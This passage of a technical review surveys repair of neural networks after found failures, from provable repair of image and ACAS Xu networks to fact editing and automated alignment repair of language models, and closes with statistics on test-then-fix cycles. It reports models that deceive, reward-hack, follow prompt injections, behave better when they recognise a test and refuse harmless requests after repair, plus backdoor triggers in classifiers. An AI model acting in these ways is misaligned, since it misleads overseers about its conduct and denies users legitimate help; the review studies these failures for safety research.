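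With more inputs, the lines become flat pieces with many corners, and their number grows quickly with the dimension of the region. Sotoudeh and Thakur could find all the pieces only along lines in the input space of large networks or across planes for medium-sized ones. This approach also requires neurons like ReLU, whose graphs consist of straight segments, but their point-wise repair works for smooth ones too.

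They used lines to repair a three-layer classifier of handwritten digits with 88,010 weights. Each line ran from a clean image to a foggy version of it, so the points along the line represented different amounts of fog. Before the repair, the network was right on 96.5% of clean test images and 19.5% of foggy ones. For comparison, they fine-tuned the network on an equal number of points sampled from the lines, with two learning rates. Each cell shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, on 10,000 foggy images and then on their clean versions.

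| Lines | PRDNN, layer 2 | PRDNN, layer 3 | Fine-tuning, rate 0.05 | Fine-tuning, rate 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | +30.7 / −1.3 | +32.1 / −5.7 | +4.2 / −56.0 | +27.5 / −8.3 |
| 25 | +35.5 / −1.8 | +38.3 / −5.5 | +22.4 / −36.5 | +51.0 / −3.8 |
| 100 | +42.9 / −2.4 | +46.0 / −5.9 | +37.7 / −31.4 | +60.0 / −3.2 |

The provable repairs clearly also helped on images outside the repair set. But with 25 or more lines, fine-tuning at the lower learning rate improved accuracy on foggy images more than either provable repair did. Sotoudeh and Thakur describe fine-tuning's generalisation as sometimes "slightly better", though with 100 lines the gap is at least 14 points. Their method's advantage is reliability, since fine-tuning at the other learning rate ruined the network's accuracy on clean images. Even the best provable repair left the network wrong on about a third of the foggy images,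 although it guaranteed correct answers everywhere on the 100 lines.

Their third task used one of the ACAS Xu networks, a family of small networks that compute how an unmanned aircraft should turn to avoid another aircraft. Each has five inputs, which describe the speeds and relative position of the two aircraft, and five outputs. The network they repaired has 13,350 weights and was known to violate a safety property that covers a five-dimensional region. Because they could handle only two dimensions, they repaired ten randomly chosen two-dimensional slices of this region. The property also accepts either of two answers, which a linear programme cannot express, so they required whichever of the two the network already scored higher.

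The repair took 21 seconds and was possible only in the last layer. It corrected 5,176 of 5,466 sampled violations outside the repair set and broke none of 5,466 correct cases, the best of the three results for provable repair. Fine-tuning left slightly fewer violations, 216, but broke 650 correct cases. The provable repair left 290 violations of the same safety property because the proof covered only ten slices of the region.

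### New attacks on repaired images

A point-wise repair can leave failures extremely close to the inputs it fixed. Chi, Ma and colleagues (2024) tested this on digit classifiers in *Patch Synthesis for Property Repair of Deep Neural Networks*. They attacked images by changing each pixel by at most a set amount, repaired the networks with several tools, and then attacked the same original images again. The table shows one typical case, with 100 attacked images and a per-pixel limit of 0.1 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. APRNN, a successor to PRDNN, keeps the network's ordinary structure, and REASSURE attaches a small patch network for each failure.

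| Tool | Given attacks corrected | Other attacks on the same images corrected | Images that withstood a fresh attack | Accuracy lost on clean images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRDNN | 100% | 47.5% | 0% | 5.6 points |
| APRNN | 100% | 46.3% | 0% | 25.8 points |
| REASSURE | 100% | 3.2% | 0% | 0 points |
| PatchPro | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0 points |

The first three repairs are overfitted, even though they come with a guarantee. They corrected every listed attack, but a new attack within the same limit still succeeded on every image.

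PatchPro, Chi and colleagues' own tool, gives a region-wise guarantee. It leaves the original network unchanged and trains a separate patch network for each repaired image, adding the patch's output to the original scores. A switch turns the patch on only for inputs in the box around that image, where no pixel differs from the image's by more than the limit. During training, a verification program calculates, for every wrong label, an upper bound on how far its score could exceed the right label's score anywhere in the box. Training pushes these bounds down, and once they are all below zero, no input in the box can get a wrong label.

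The bounds are too high at first because the program encloses each ReLU between straight lines. Suppose a neuron's input can be anything from −2 to 2. The upper line runs from an output of 0 at −2 to an output of 2 at 2, so at an input of 0 it allows an output of 1 when the true output is 0. If the program splits the box so that the neuron's input runs from −2 to 0 in one half and from 0 to 2 in the other, the enclosure is exact in each half. PatchPro splits boxes this way when it cannot complete a proof, choosing the pixel that seems to contribute most to the error.

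Chi and colleagues report that PatchPro succeeded for all three digit networks, with limits up to 0.3 and up to 1,000 boxes. These regions have 784 dimensions, far more than lines or planes. But the switch has to compare each input with stored images whose correct labels the developer already knows. A program that returned the stored label for any input in a box would have the same guarantee without patch networks. The method's practical value therefore depends on how well it works on inputs outside the boxes.

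For those inputs, PatchPro uses all the patches that belong to the label the original network predicts, and it offers no proof. On CIFAR-10 photographs, a repaired VGG19 network was 93.4% accurate under new attacks, and a repaired ResNet18 network was 88.3% accurate. Both figures equal the networks' accuracy on clean photographs, and both were the same whether the repair used 50 images or 1,000. Rice and colleagues' networks, which were trained on attacked images throughout, did far worse.

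This is probably because Chi and colleagues select the patches using the network's prediction on the clean photograph, then keep the same patches for every attacked version of it. If the network correctly classifies a clean photograph of a dog, the dog patches are in place before the attack starts. A deployed system would receive only the attacked photograph, which the network may misclassify as a cat. They suggest using an existing detection method to recover the right label, so the protection in a deployed system would depend on how well that method works.

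The CIFAR-10 repairs also lack a proof for the given images. Verifying such a large network in full required too much computation, so Chi and colleagues verified only its last layers, on a range of values estimated from sampled attacks. They acknowledge that this gives up the guarantee, although in their abstract they claim provable repair in all cases across several high-dimensional datasets.

### Repairing a whole safety property

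The ACAS Xu networks suit region-wise repair much better than image classifiers do. They have only five inputs, and engineers can define the region from the physical situation without waiting for a failure. One property, as stated in *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Network Defects by Preimage Synthesis* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025), requires the network to advise "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far away and much slower.

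Chi and colleagues repaired 35 ACAS Xu networks that violate this property, adding to each a single patch network as large as the original. The repaired networks were right on all 5,000 violations in a separate test set, and their answers on 5,000 other test inputs did not change. PRDNN, which started from 500 listed violations, corrected an average of 97.3% of the separate violations but changed 88.8% of the answers on the other test inputs.

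Ma and colleagues' ProRepair changes the existing weights instead of adding patch networks. It divides a network into early layers, which extract features from the input, and the last few layers, which turn those features into an answer. For one failing input, it searches near the input's features for a small box of feature values for which the last layers provably give the right answer. It then trains the early layers until the input's features fall inside this box. It leaves the last layers unchanged, which is meant to protect the network's other answers.

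To repair a region, ProRepair looks for an input that violates the property badly, repairs it, and runs a verification program on the whole region. If the program cannot complete the proof, ProRepair cuts the region in half and repeats the process on the pieces. The cut goes through the input dimension with the largest

score = width of the region in that dimension × estimated influence of that dimension on the violated conditions

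ProRepair repaired all 36 ACAS Xu networks that Ma and colleagues tried, taking 1 to 21 seconds each and dividing the region into 22 to 445 pieces. APRNN repaired eight, even though the researchers had divided the region into more than 500 pieces for it beforehand. Chi and colleagues had already reported provable repairs for 35 of these networks and credited an older tool, ART, with the same, although Ma and colleagues describe APRNN as the best existing method. ProRepair's more useful advance is that it needs no second network. Ma and colleagues did not measure how the 36 repairs changed the networks' other answers. They note that the original training and test data are not public, but they could have compared the repaired networks with the unrepaired ones.

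ProRepair also handles larger regions around images than APRNN does. APRNN has to check every corner of a region, and there are 65,536 corners when 16 pixel values can vary. On CIFAR-10 photographs, APRNN could handle at most nine varying values. ProRepair succeeded in all 50 attempts with 40 varying values and in 41 of 50 with 160, when each value could change by up to 2/255. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 values, so even the largest of these regions leaves about 95% of them fixed.

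In another test, ProRepair succeeded in 49 of 50 attempts when all 784 pixels of a handwritten digit could vary, but each pixel could change by only 0.001. Neighbouring brightness levels in an ordinary image file are 1/255 apart, or about 0.004, so no other image that such a file could store falls within that range.

Ma and colleagues say the verification program sets the limit. When they replaced it with a cruder one, the number of successes with 160 varying values fell from 41 to zero. They estimate that fast verification programs can handle networks of up to about 100,000 neurons.

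### The same guarantee with different results elsewhere

Ma and colleagues also ran a point-wise comparison of the four tools on handwritten digits with 15 kinds of corruption. For each kind, they gave every tool 100 corrupted images that the network got wrong, then tested the repaired network on 9,000 other images with the same corruption. The table shows the accuracy of a small network with six layers of 100 neurons. On this network, all four tools corrected all 100 images for every corruption. On a larger network, with nine layers of 200 neurons, APRNN found no repair for at least one corruption.

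| | Clean images | Unseen images, average of 15 corruptions | Unseen images, fog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 96.29% | 75.26% | 23.20% |
| REASSURE | 96.29% | 75.39% | 23.20% |
| PRDNN | 93.76% | 76.71% | 30.03% |
| APRNN | 93.44% | 80.25% | 56.21% |
| ProRepair | 95.60% | 88.08% | 81.93% |

So a repair proved correct on 100 images can still do well or badly on the others. REASSURE in effect memorized the repaired images, while ProRepair learned something general about fog. ProRepair probably did better because it trains the early layers by gradient descent, which is close to ordinary fine-tuning. This comparison includes no fine-tuned network, and fine-tuning did best in Sotoudeh and Thakur's fog experiment, so it is unclear how much the proved target box adds.

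A repair can also severely reduce accuracy on other inputs. In one of Ma and colleagues' tests, a white square in the corner of an image triggered a backdoor in a traffic-sign classifier. PRDNN and APRNN both corrected all 50 images they were given, but accuracy on clean signs fell from 97.5% to 23.03% with PRDNN and to 19.79% with APRNN. With ProRepair, the classifier kept 97.32% accuracy on clean signs and was right on 95.15% of unseen images with the square. But on a 100-label classifier whose backdoor was triggered by a faint pattern blended into the whole image, ProRepair achieved only 32.79% accuracy on unseen images.

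### Choosing the region

The main argument for region-wise repair is that it makes overfitting impossible inside the region. Testing on a held-out set can miss a rare failure, but a correct proof rules out every failure in the region. The argument against relying on it is that the proof covers only that region, which someone has to choose.

For images, researchers usually draw the regions around failures that tests or attacks have found, so the proof covers only those kinds of failure. Adding more regions helps, but each one covers a tiny part of the possible inputs.

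Larger regions bring back the problem of wrong labels. A region-wise condition requires the same answer everywhere in the region, so if the region includes an image of a 5 changed so much that it now shows a 1, the repair forces the network to label that image a 5. Regions can also contradict each other. If an image of a 1 and an image of a 7 differ by at most 0.5 at every pixel, boxes that allow changes of 0.3 will overlap, and no classifier can give both labels to the images they share. A solver can detect this contradiction, but a wrong label within a single region creates no contradiction to detect.

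The shape of a region also involves assumptions. The points on Sotoudeh and Thakur's lines are blends of a clear image and a foggy one, but real fog of medium density may not look like a blend. A box that limits the change to each pixel leaves out a photograph taken one step to the left, because the step changes almost every pixel, even though a person would hardly notice the difference.

These difficulties are much smaller for aircraft, where the inputs are distance, speed and angle and the requirement is stated in those terms. An engineer can write "far away and much slower" as limits on three numbers, but nobody can define the set of all stop sign photographs by limits on pixel values.

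## Does repair from found failures work on language models?

The comparison by You and colleagues tested all 16 methods on image classifiers. Sohn and colleagues had also used Arachne on a tweet classifier, but one with only three labels. A language model writes text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, so it has no short list of possible answers, and the larger models have billions of weights. Rankings from image classifiers may therefore not hold for language models. Most of the evidence for language models comes from fine-tuning on failures and from rewriting a few weights to change a single fact.

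### Fine-tuning, then testing again

Ribeiro and Lundberg (2022), in *Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models*, described an early version of the full cycle. Their tool, AdaTest, uses the language model GPT-3 to write tests for another model. A test is an input with an expectation, for example that a sentiment classifier should not call "I am a racial minority" negative. A person, acting as the test oracle, accepts or rejects each suggestion, and GPT-3 uses the accepted tests as examples for its next batch. The developer then fine-tunes the classifier on the tests and runs the search again on the repaired version, looking for errors that the repair introduced.

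The second search matters because the first repair often overcorrects. After Ribeiro and Lundberg taught a classifier that neutral statements about immigration are not negative, it often labelled strongly worded statements such as "I oppose the Muslim ban" neutral as well. Another round of tests found this error, and fine-tuning on both kinds of statement corrected it.

Ribeiro and Lundberg measured the effect of repair on RoBERTa-Large, a language model that they had trained to spot duplicate questions and to judge sentiment. They tested it with CheckList, an existing suite of tests written from templates and grouped by topic. A topic failed if the classifier got more than 20% of its tests wrong. Before repair, 22 of 53 topics failed for duplicate questions and 11 of 39 for sentiment. For six of the worst topics in each task, they started with five examples and repeated the cycle until new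 failures became hard to find. This averaged 2.83 rounds and 41.6 tests per topic for duplicate questions, and 3.83 rounds and 55.8 tests for sentiment. For comparison, they fine-tuned on 50 of CheckList's own examples per topic. In both cases they mixed in an equal amount of the original training data.

Training on AdaTest's tests usually fixed the topics they covered and some others, and broke none, while training on the CheckList examples often broke other topics. On duplicate questions, about 250 AdaTest tests fixed 11 topics. At least five of those had supplied no training examples, but about half of the failing topics still failed. The next table shows accuracy after training on all six topics.

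| Test data | Before repair | CheckList examples | AdaTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate questions, same source as training | 91.9% | 91.0% | 91.1% |
| Duplicate questions, difficult set from elsewhere | 44.4% | 32.9% | 53.8% |
| Sentiment, same source as training | 76.8% | 76.3% | 75.8% |
| Sentiment, difficult set from elsewhere | 62.0% | 63.0% | 67.0% |

The gains on the difficult sets are the best evidence, because neither GPT-3 nor the person choosing the tests had used them. But the claim that AdaTest fixes bugs without adding new ones is too strong. The repaired classifier made about eight more errors per 1,000 ordinary pairs of questions, a statistically significant increase. The topic count can also miss damage, because a topic whose error rate rises from 5% to 19% does not count as broken.

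Classifiers trained only on the first round of tests tended to start failing on other topics. Later rounds also added more data, but the amount of data probably does not explain the difference between rounds, because up to 500 CheckList examples per topic gave results similar to 50.

AdaTest had a more realistic trial with a team at a large software company that was building a classifier to find tasks in emails and meeting notes. The team had already used CheckList to look for bugs and GPT-3 to write extra training data. One member then spent about three hours on AdaTest's cycle. Ribeiro and Lundberg compared the versions of the classifier on two new datasets from sources the team had not trained on. They measured F1, which combines the share of real tasks that the classifier finds with the share of its detections that are correct. The original classifier scored 51.4 and 54.4, the version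 with the team's GPT-3 data scored 65.6 and 66.0, and the AdaTest version scored 77.3 and 76.5.

Follow-up work has focused on finding failures. *Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs* (2023) introduced AdaTest++, which gives model auditors a better view of the topics they have covered. Repair has since become more automated.

### Editing a single fact

Weight editing is the closest counterpart of Arachne's patches. It changes a small part of a language model and is meant to alter one answer while leaving the others unchanged. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) studied several editing methods on GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters. One of these methods, ROME, rewrites one weight matrix in one layer.

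ROME treats this matrix as a memory. The layer receives a list of numbers that represents the subject of the sentence, called the key, and multiplies it by the matrix to get another list, the value, which carries information about the subject. The edit changes the matrix so that the subject's key produces a new value. In its simplest form, such an edit also affects every other key x:

change in output for x = (new value − old value) × (k · x) ÷ (k · k)

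Here k is the key of the edited subject, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the products. Suppose the edited subject is Paris and its key is (1, 0). A key of (0.6, 0.8) for Marseille would receive 60% of the change, and a key of (0, 1) would receive none. An edit therefore tends to affect similar subjects too. ROME uses statistics about keys from a large body of text to limit this.

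Hase and colleagues measured three things, which correspond to the repair set, unseen failures of the same kind, and broken answers. The rewrite score shows whether the edit worked on the exact prompt:

rewrite score = (new probability of the target − old probability) ÷ (1 − old probability)

If the target's probability rises from 0.02 to 0.90, the score is 0.88 ÷ 0.98, or about 0.90. The paraphrase score applies the same formula to rewordings of the prompt. The neighbourhood score measures whether answers about similar subjects stay the same, such as which country Marseille is in after an edit about Paris.

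Every edit in the main dataset, CounterFact, replaces a true fact with a false one, such as that the Autonomous University of Madrid is in Sweden. This tests whether a method can change an answer, but a real repair corrects a false answer. That may be easier, because a true fact fits what the model has learned elsewhere.

### Whether localisation predicts a successful edit

ROME's developers used causal tracing, a method for finding where a model holds a fact, to choose which layer to edit. In one example, the model completes the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of", giving "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. Adding random noise to the subject's representation cuts this to 0.001. The researchers then copy the internal values of a few layers from the first run into the noisy run. If the probability recovers, those layers carried the information.

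Hase and colleagues tested whether edits work better in layers where tracing locates the fact, using 652 facts that GPT-J could already complete correctly. In most layers, they found almost no relation between the tracing result and the success of the edit, and in the layer that ROME normally edits the correlation was slightly negative (−0.13). The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in ROME's rewrite score, and adding the tracing result raised this only to 94.8%.

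These percentages are weaker evidence than they seem. ROME's average rewrite score was above 96% in every layer tested except the last, so most of the variation probably came from that one layer, which left tracing little to explain. The broader experiments are more persuasive. Across four editing methods and five versions of the task, including erasing a fact and strengthening it, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points.

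Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store the same fact, and that an edit in one can override what the others contribute. If so, a successful edit does not show that the fact was stored in the edited layer. The same caution applies to the weights that Arachne selects. Localisation did help Sun and colleagues remove backdoors, but they had a clean copy of the network to compare with, and nobody has one for a fact that a language model learned wrongly.

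### What an edit reaches

High rewrite scores partly depend on how researchers test the edited model. Many evaluations use teacher forcing, which gives the model the correct earlier tokens of the answer while it predicts the next one. Suppose the new answer is "New York City" and the edited model begins with "Los". The test replaces "Los" with "New", the model continues with "York" and "City", and it gets two of the three tokens right. Without that replacement, it would have written "Los Angeles". *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) reports that every method it tested did worse when the model had to continue from its own words, and that the weaker methods lost most. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) still describes the same drop in existing methods after large changes to the weights.

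An edited model can also give the new answer and then return to the old one a few words later. For this reason, *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models* (2025) counts an edit as successful only if the new answer appears within 50 tokens and the old one does not.

Paraphrase tests reword the question but keep the same answer, so a model can pass by linking the subject to the new answer. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) changed the form of the answer. After an edit that made English the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux, the researchers asked the model whether the statement "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is English" was true or false. All the methods did much worse on such questions, even those with very high success on the original prompt. These repairs are overfitted because the model has learned to produce a word in a certain place, and apparently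 little about the fact.

Updating facts that follow from the edited one is even harder. *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors* (2025) gives the example of an edit that replaces Rishi Sunak with Keir Starmer as prime minister, after which the model should also change its answer about who is married to the British prime minister. In *Benchmarking Safety Risks of Knowledge-Intensive Reasoning under Malicious Knowledge Editing* (2026), edits succeeded at high rates, but the models did much worse on questions that needed several steps of reasoning from the edited fact. The gap was wider in smaller models.

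The results on unrelated facts look better. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) edited two models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. Their average accuracy on six unrelated tasks stayed within 0.5 points of the original for one model and 1.8 points for the other. These are net figures, so they can stay nearly the same even if many individual answers change.

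The choice of unrelated questions matters too. *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (2026) illustrates the standard check for damage with an edit about which fictional universe Superman belongs to and an unrelated question about baseball's home run record. An edit could garble everything the model knows about comic books and still pass this check. Questions about neighbouring subjects are a better test, because spillover should be greatest there.

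### Automated repair of ten kinds of misbehaviour

Developers want to correct factual errors, which a test can check word by word, but also broader habits, such as flattering users or helping with harmful requests. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) presents an agent that fine-tunes a language model to reduce safety failures with little human involvement. The agent cut the rate of several failures, including sycophancy (agreeing with users at the expense of the truth) and political bias, by more than the non-adaptive methods in the comparison did.

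A much larger study followed in August 2026. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 develop repairs for ten failures, one at a time. Five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours on each failure. They repeatedly proposed a training method, tried it for about 30 minutes on a small language model and saw its score. They were not allowed to train on the tests or copy answers from a stronger model.

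Chen and colleagues defined each failure as a specific behaviour that existing benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions with a scoring rule) could measure. Deception, for example, meant stating something the model privately knows to be false when someone puts it under pressure. Other failures included hallucination, which meant making claims that a given source does not support, and complying with harmful requests disguised by a jailbreak, a wording designed to get past a model's refusals. They chose a model for each failure that had plenty of room to improve. The score on each benchmark was the share of the remaining gap that a repair closed:

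share closed = (score after − score before) ÷ (1 − score before)

If a repair raises a model from 60 to 70 correct answers on 100 cases, it closes 25% of the gap to a perfect score. Like a change in accuracy, this share is net of any cases the repair broke. Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and the agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the shares across them, which falls to zero if any benchmark fails to improve.

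To test whether the repairs generalised, Chen and colleagues withheld from the agents one benchmark for each failure, which had to involve the same mechanism in different material. They treat lying under pressure and following an instruction to lie as different mechanisms, so the held-out benchmark for deception covers only the first. This corresponds to testing unseen failures of the same type in the image experiments. For all ten failures, the top-ranked repair beat the original model on the held-out benchmark. The repairs they selected for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and did better than the original on almost all the audits with Petri, a tool in which one language model invents scenarios to provoke another over several turns.

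The size of the improvement depends heavily on the test. According to Anthropic, the agents closed 85% of the gap for deception. But in a three-turn Petri audit, which scores conversations from 1 (safe) to 10, the winning repair for deception lowered the average from 7.5 to about 5.7, only 28% of the way to a perfect score. A repair from the middle of the ranking did just as well. For prompt injection, where a model obeys instructions hidden in the data it processes, the winning repair lowered the score from 8.7 to 2.1.

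The agents needed several varied benchmarks to avoid overfitting their repairs. When they worked on a single prompt-injection benchmark, their best repair closed 70.9% of the gap there, but it closed only 2.0% on one unseen benchmark and made the model worse on another (−11.9%). Similarly, when three teams each worked on a different jailbreak benchmark, their gains on the other benchmarks averaged close to zero.

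### What the automated repairs cost

Chen and colleagues rejected any repair that clearly damaged general ability, which they measured with 300 knowledge questions, 200 maths problems and 200 prompts that check whether a model follows instructions exactly. In the paper's appendix, instruction-following fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12.0 points in five of them. Knowledge held up in eight cases and maths in seven, but maths fell 10 points after the repair for reward hacking (exploiting a scoring rule instead of doing what the user wants). These results are less favourable than Anthropic's summary, which describes the fixes as working "without degrading capabilities".

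Each of these drops was within the margin of error, because the check could reliably detect only losses of more than about 11 to 13 points. But all ten scores fell. If the repairs had no effect and the results were independent, the probability of that would be 1 in 1,024. The true probability is somewhat higher because several repairs started from the same model, but a real loss is still much more likely than chance. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their check rules out a collapse but does not show that ability is unchanged.

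Repair can also make a model refuse harmless requests. In a second experiment, 12 agents spent a week repairing ten kinds of harmful behaviour at once in a model with 32 billion parameters. This time Petri supplied the score, and the researchers rejected any version that refused harmless requests measurably more often than the original. Of 73 rejected versions, 69 failed this check. One rejected version closed 64.5% of the gap on sycophancy, compared with 16.7% for the best version that passed. That version still had a slightly higher refusal score than the original (1.047 against 1.011, where 1 means no unjustified refusals), which used up nearly all of the allowed increase. With a 72-billion-parameter model, 84 of 90 rejections involved excessive refusal.

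### When the model may recognise the test

Testing on held-out cases reveals when an image classifier has memorised its repair set. With a language model, the same check may miss that the model has learned to behave well whenever a conversation looks like a test, because the held-out cases look like tests too.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 20% of the conversations it takes to be real and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 10% of the test conversations, the measured rate of misbehaviour is 18%. If training raises recognition to 90% and changes nothing else, the measured rate falls to 2%, but the model behaves as before with real users.

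In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, trained models to read and reason about written rules against covert actions, such as secretly breaking a restriction or hiding information from the user. For OpenAI's o3, the rate of covert actions across a wide range of tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the models' written reasoning often showed that they suspected a test, and experiments that varied this suspicion found that it made covert actions less likely. The researchers therefore could not rule out that it accounted for part of the fall. Their results suggest that the training helped, but 0.4% is not a reliable estimate of how often the model would act covertly in real use.

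Chen and colleagues tried to guard against models recognizing tests in their experiments on larger models. A second language model rated each conversation from 1 (no sign that the model suspected a test) to 10 (the model said so unprompted and explained how it knew). They rejected repairs that raised the average. The original models with 32 and 72 billion parameters averaged 1.000 and 1.002, so they almost never voiced suspicion. Recognition is therefore a less likely explanation for their improvement than for o3's. The ten separate repairs of small models had no such check.

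The rating covers only what a model writes, so a model that recognises a test without mentioning it would pass. This limitation matters more for stronger models. Chen and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 repair an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, using about 2,400 training examples. The repaired model scored 65% on a Petri audit, against 72% for the version Anthropic released after full training. They applied the recognition check here too, but the same kind of audit had been used to choose among more than 50 attempts. No separate test without an audit's usual features confirmed the 65%.

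## What can a test-then-fix cycle establish about safety?

After a repair, a neural network can pass the tests it previously failed and still be far from safe enough to use. A developer may conclude otherwise by applying reasoning that comes from ordinary software. Simple arithmetic shows how wrong that conclusion can be.

### A clean run on the inputs used for repair

Suppose a developer collects 10,000 inputs from a network's real operation, labels them, and finds that the network gets 12 wrong. A repair method uses all 10,000 to correct the 12 failures and preserve the correct outputs on the other 9,988. The repaired network then gets all 10,000 right.

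A clean run normally gives a bound on the failure rate. If the true rate is p, the probability that a network passes n independent inputs is

(1 − p)ⁿ

which falls to 5% when p is about 3 ÷ n. A network with a failure rate above 3 in 10,000 would pass 10,000 fresh inputs less than 5% of the time. So the developer claims, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below 3 in 10,000.

The claim is wrong because the repair method chose the new weights so that the network would pass on these inputs. The failures and the correct cases have both become training data. A network that had memorised the 12 right answers would pass too, so the clean run shows only that the repair worked on these inputs.

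The true rate depends on what the repair does to inputs it never used:

new failure rate = old failure rate × (1 − repair rate) + negative flip rate

If the repair fixes 60% of unseen failures and breaks 5 of every 10,000 unseen inputs, the new failure rate is 0.0012 × 0.4 + 0.0005 = 0.00098, or 9.8 per 10,000. That is lower than the original 12 per 10,000, but the improvement is far smaller than one would expect from the clean run, and the new rate is more than three times the developer's bound.

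These assumptions are generous. The 60% is close to what Sohn and colleagues measured for Arachne on the single type of failure each patch targeted. The 5 in 10,000 is close to the result for VERE, a very cautious method that uses a verification technique to choose and limit its changes. In the comparison by You and colleagues, VERE broke only 0.06% of the CIFAR-10 test images, but it also fixed only 0.53% of the errors. The table applies several pairs of rates to the network with 12 failures.

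| Repair | Unseen failures fixed | New errors per 10,000 inputs | Failures per 10,000 after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| The example | 60% | 5 | 9.8 |
| Same repair rate, no new errors | 60% | 0 | 4.8 |
| VERE's rates on CIFAR-10 | 0.53% | 6 | 17.9 |
| Arachne's rates on CIFAR-10 | 5.42% | 75 | 86 |

The last two rows probably exaggerate the harm. The CIFAR-10 network was wrong on nearly 14% of its inputs, and a much more accurate network should have fewer borderline answers for a repair to break. But even a repair that breaks nothing must fix at least 75% of the unseen failures to meet the claimed bound.

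At a failure rate of 9.8 in 10,000, a fresh sample of only 3,000 labelled inputs has about a 95% chance of containing at least one failure, which would expose the false claim.

### Repeating the cycle

The developer might answer that the next round will catch whatever this one missed. If each round fixes 60% of the remaining failures and causes new failures on 5 in 10,000 inputs, the failure rate changes as follows:

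| Rounds of repair | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | Many |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures per 10,000 unseen inputs | 12 | 9.8 | 8.9 | 8.6 | 8.3 |

The failure rate settles at the negative flip rate divided by the repair rate, here 0.0005 ÷ 0.6, because at that point each repair creates as many failures as it removes. Every round can still end with no failures on its own repair set. In practice the two rates will vary from round to round. A developer could do better with more cautious repairs, or worse, as when Arachne's 15 successive repairs of a photograph classifier lowered its accuracy on unseen images.

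*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) examines the same cycle in ordinary software. It treats each fix as producing a new program, which runs for some time before it fails. Reliability growth models fit a trend to these times to estimate the reliability of the latest program. Butler and Finelli argue that such models do not remove the need for impractical amounts of testing when lives depend on the software. If the target is one failure in a billion hours, running one copy of the program for that long would take about 114,000 years.

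Littlewood and Strigini (1993) came to a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They showed that a long run without failure supports only a modest prediction, if the developer has no other evidence. In a simple version of the argument, every failure rate is equally likely at the outset, and the program has passed n inputs. The probability that it also passes the next m is

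(n + 1) ÷ (n + m + 1)

After a program handles 10,000 inputs without a failure, the chance that it also handles the next 10,000 without one is about 50%. This assumes that nobody changes the program. After a change, the count should restart at zero unless there is good reason to think the change did no harm. For ordinary code, the reason might be that an edit affects only one function, which the rest of the program never calls. A weight in a network usually affects the answers for many inputs, so this reason rarely applies.

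### What the old network's results are still worth

Small changes in training can alter a noticeable share of a network's answers. *Towards regression testing and regression-free update for deep learning systems* (2025) measured regressions, or newly broken answers, on handwritten digits, clothes and photographs. Changing only the random seed, which sets the random choices made during training, gave an average regression rate of 1.53%. A method designed to suppress regressions lowered it to 0.69%. If these are shares of all inputs, even the lower rate means 69 new errors in 10,000, nearly six times the 12 failures in the example. Retraining from a new seed changes every weight, so a patch to a few weights should break fewer answers, but the developer still has to measure how many.

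The old results do not become useless. The 12 failures in 10,000 are a fair estimate for the old network, because the developer collected them before the repair. Any new error is an input on which the two networks give different answers, so

new failure rate ≤ old failure rate + share of inputs on which the two networks disagree

Counting the inputs on which the original and repaired networks disagree requires no labels, so the developer can run both on 100,000 fresh operational inputs and label only the disagreements. In the example, these would include about 72 inputs that the repair fixed and 50 that it broke, plus any on which one wrong answer replaced another. Labelling them shows whether the repair fixed more inputs than it broke.

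The difference of 22 has a standard error of about 11, so 100,000 inputs are barely enough to establish a gain this small. The method measures only the change, so the estimate of the total failure rate still has the uncertainty of the original sample. With 12 failures observed, the old network's true rate could plausibly be between about 6 and 21 in 10,000.

### Checking the same held-out set again and again

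Developers who keep their test inputs out of the repair can still overfit to them by using the test score to decide what to try next. *The reusable holdout* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) demonstrated this problem on data with random labels, where no classifier could beat guessing. When an analyst used the held-out set to help choose which variables to include, the classifier looked clearly better than chance on that set but was right only half the time on fresh data.

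Their remedy is a program that controls the analyst's access to the held-out set. For each question, it compares the result on the training data with the result on the held-out data. If the two are close, it returns only the training result, which reveals almost nothing about the held-out inputs. If they are far apart, it returns the held-out result with random noise added, and it does this only a limited number of times. The analyst can then use the same held-out set many more times before the results become misleading.

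This helps less with rare failures. In the example, the failure rate is zero on the repair set and about 0.1% on fresh inputs, so a program that ignored differences of less than one percentage point would report no problem. Such a program would work better for the repair rate on held-out failures, where the gap between 100% on the repair set and 60% elsewhere is large. But a developer with only 12 failures would have few to hold out.

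Drawing a fresh sample in every round avoids reusing one, but the result is still misleading if the developer stops at the first clean sample. Suppose the repairs achieve nothing and the true failure rate stays at 3 in 10,000. Each fresh sample of 10,000 has about a 5% chance of containing no failures, so after 14 rounds there is a better than even chance that at least one sample has been clean. A developer who reported only that last round would claim far more confidence than the whole process justifies.

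A standard correction divides the allowed 5% chance of error among the rounds. Round k can receive

5% ÷ (k × (k + 1))

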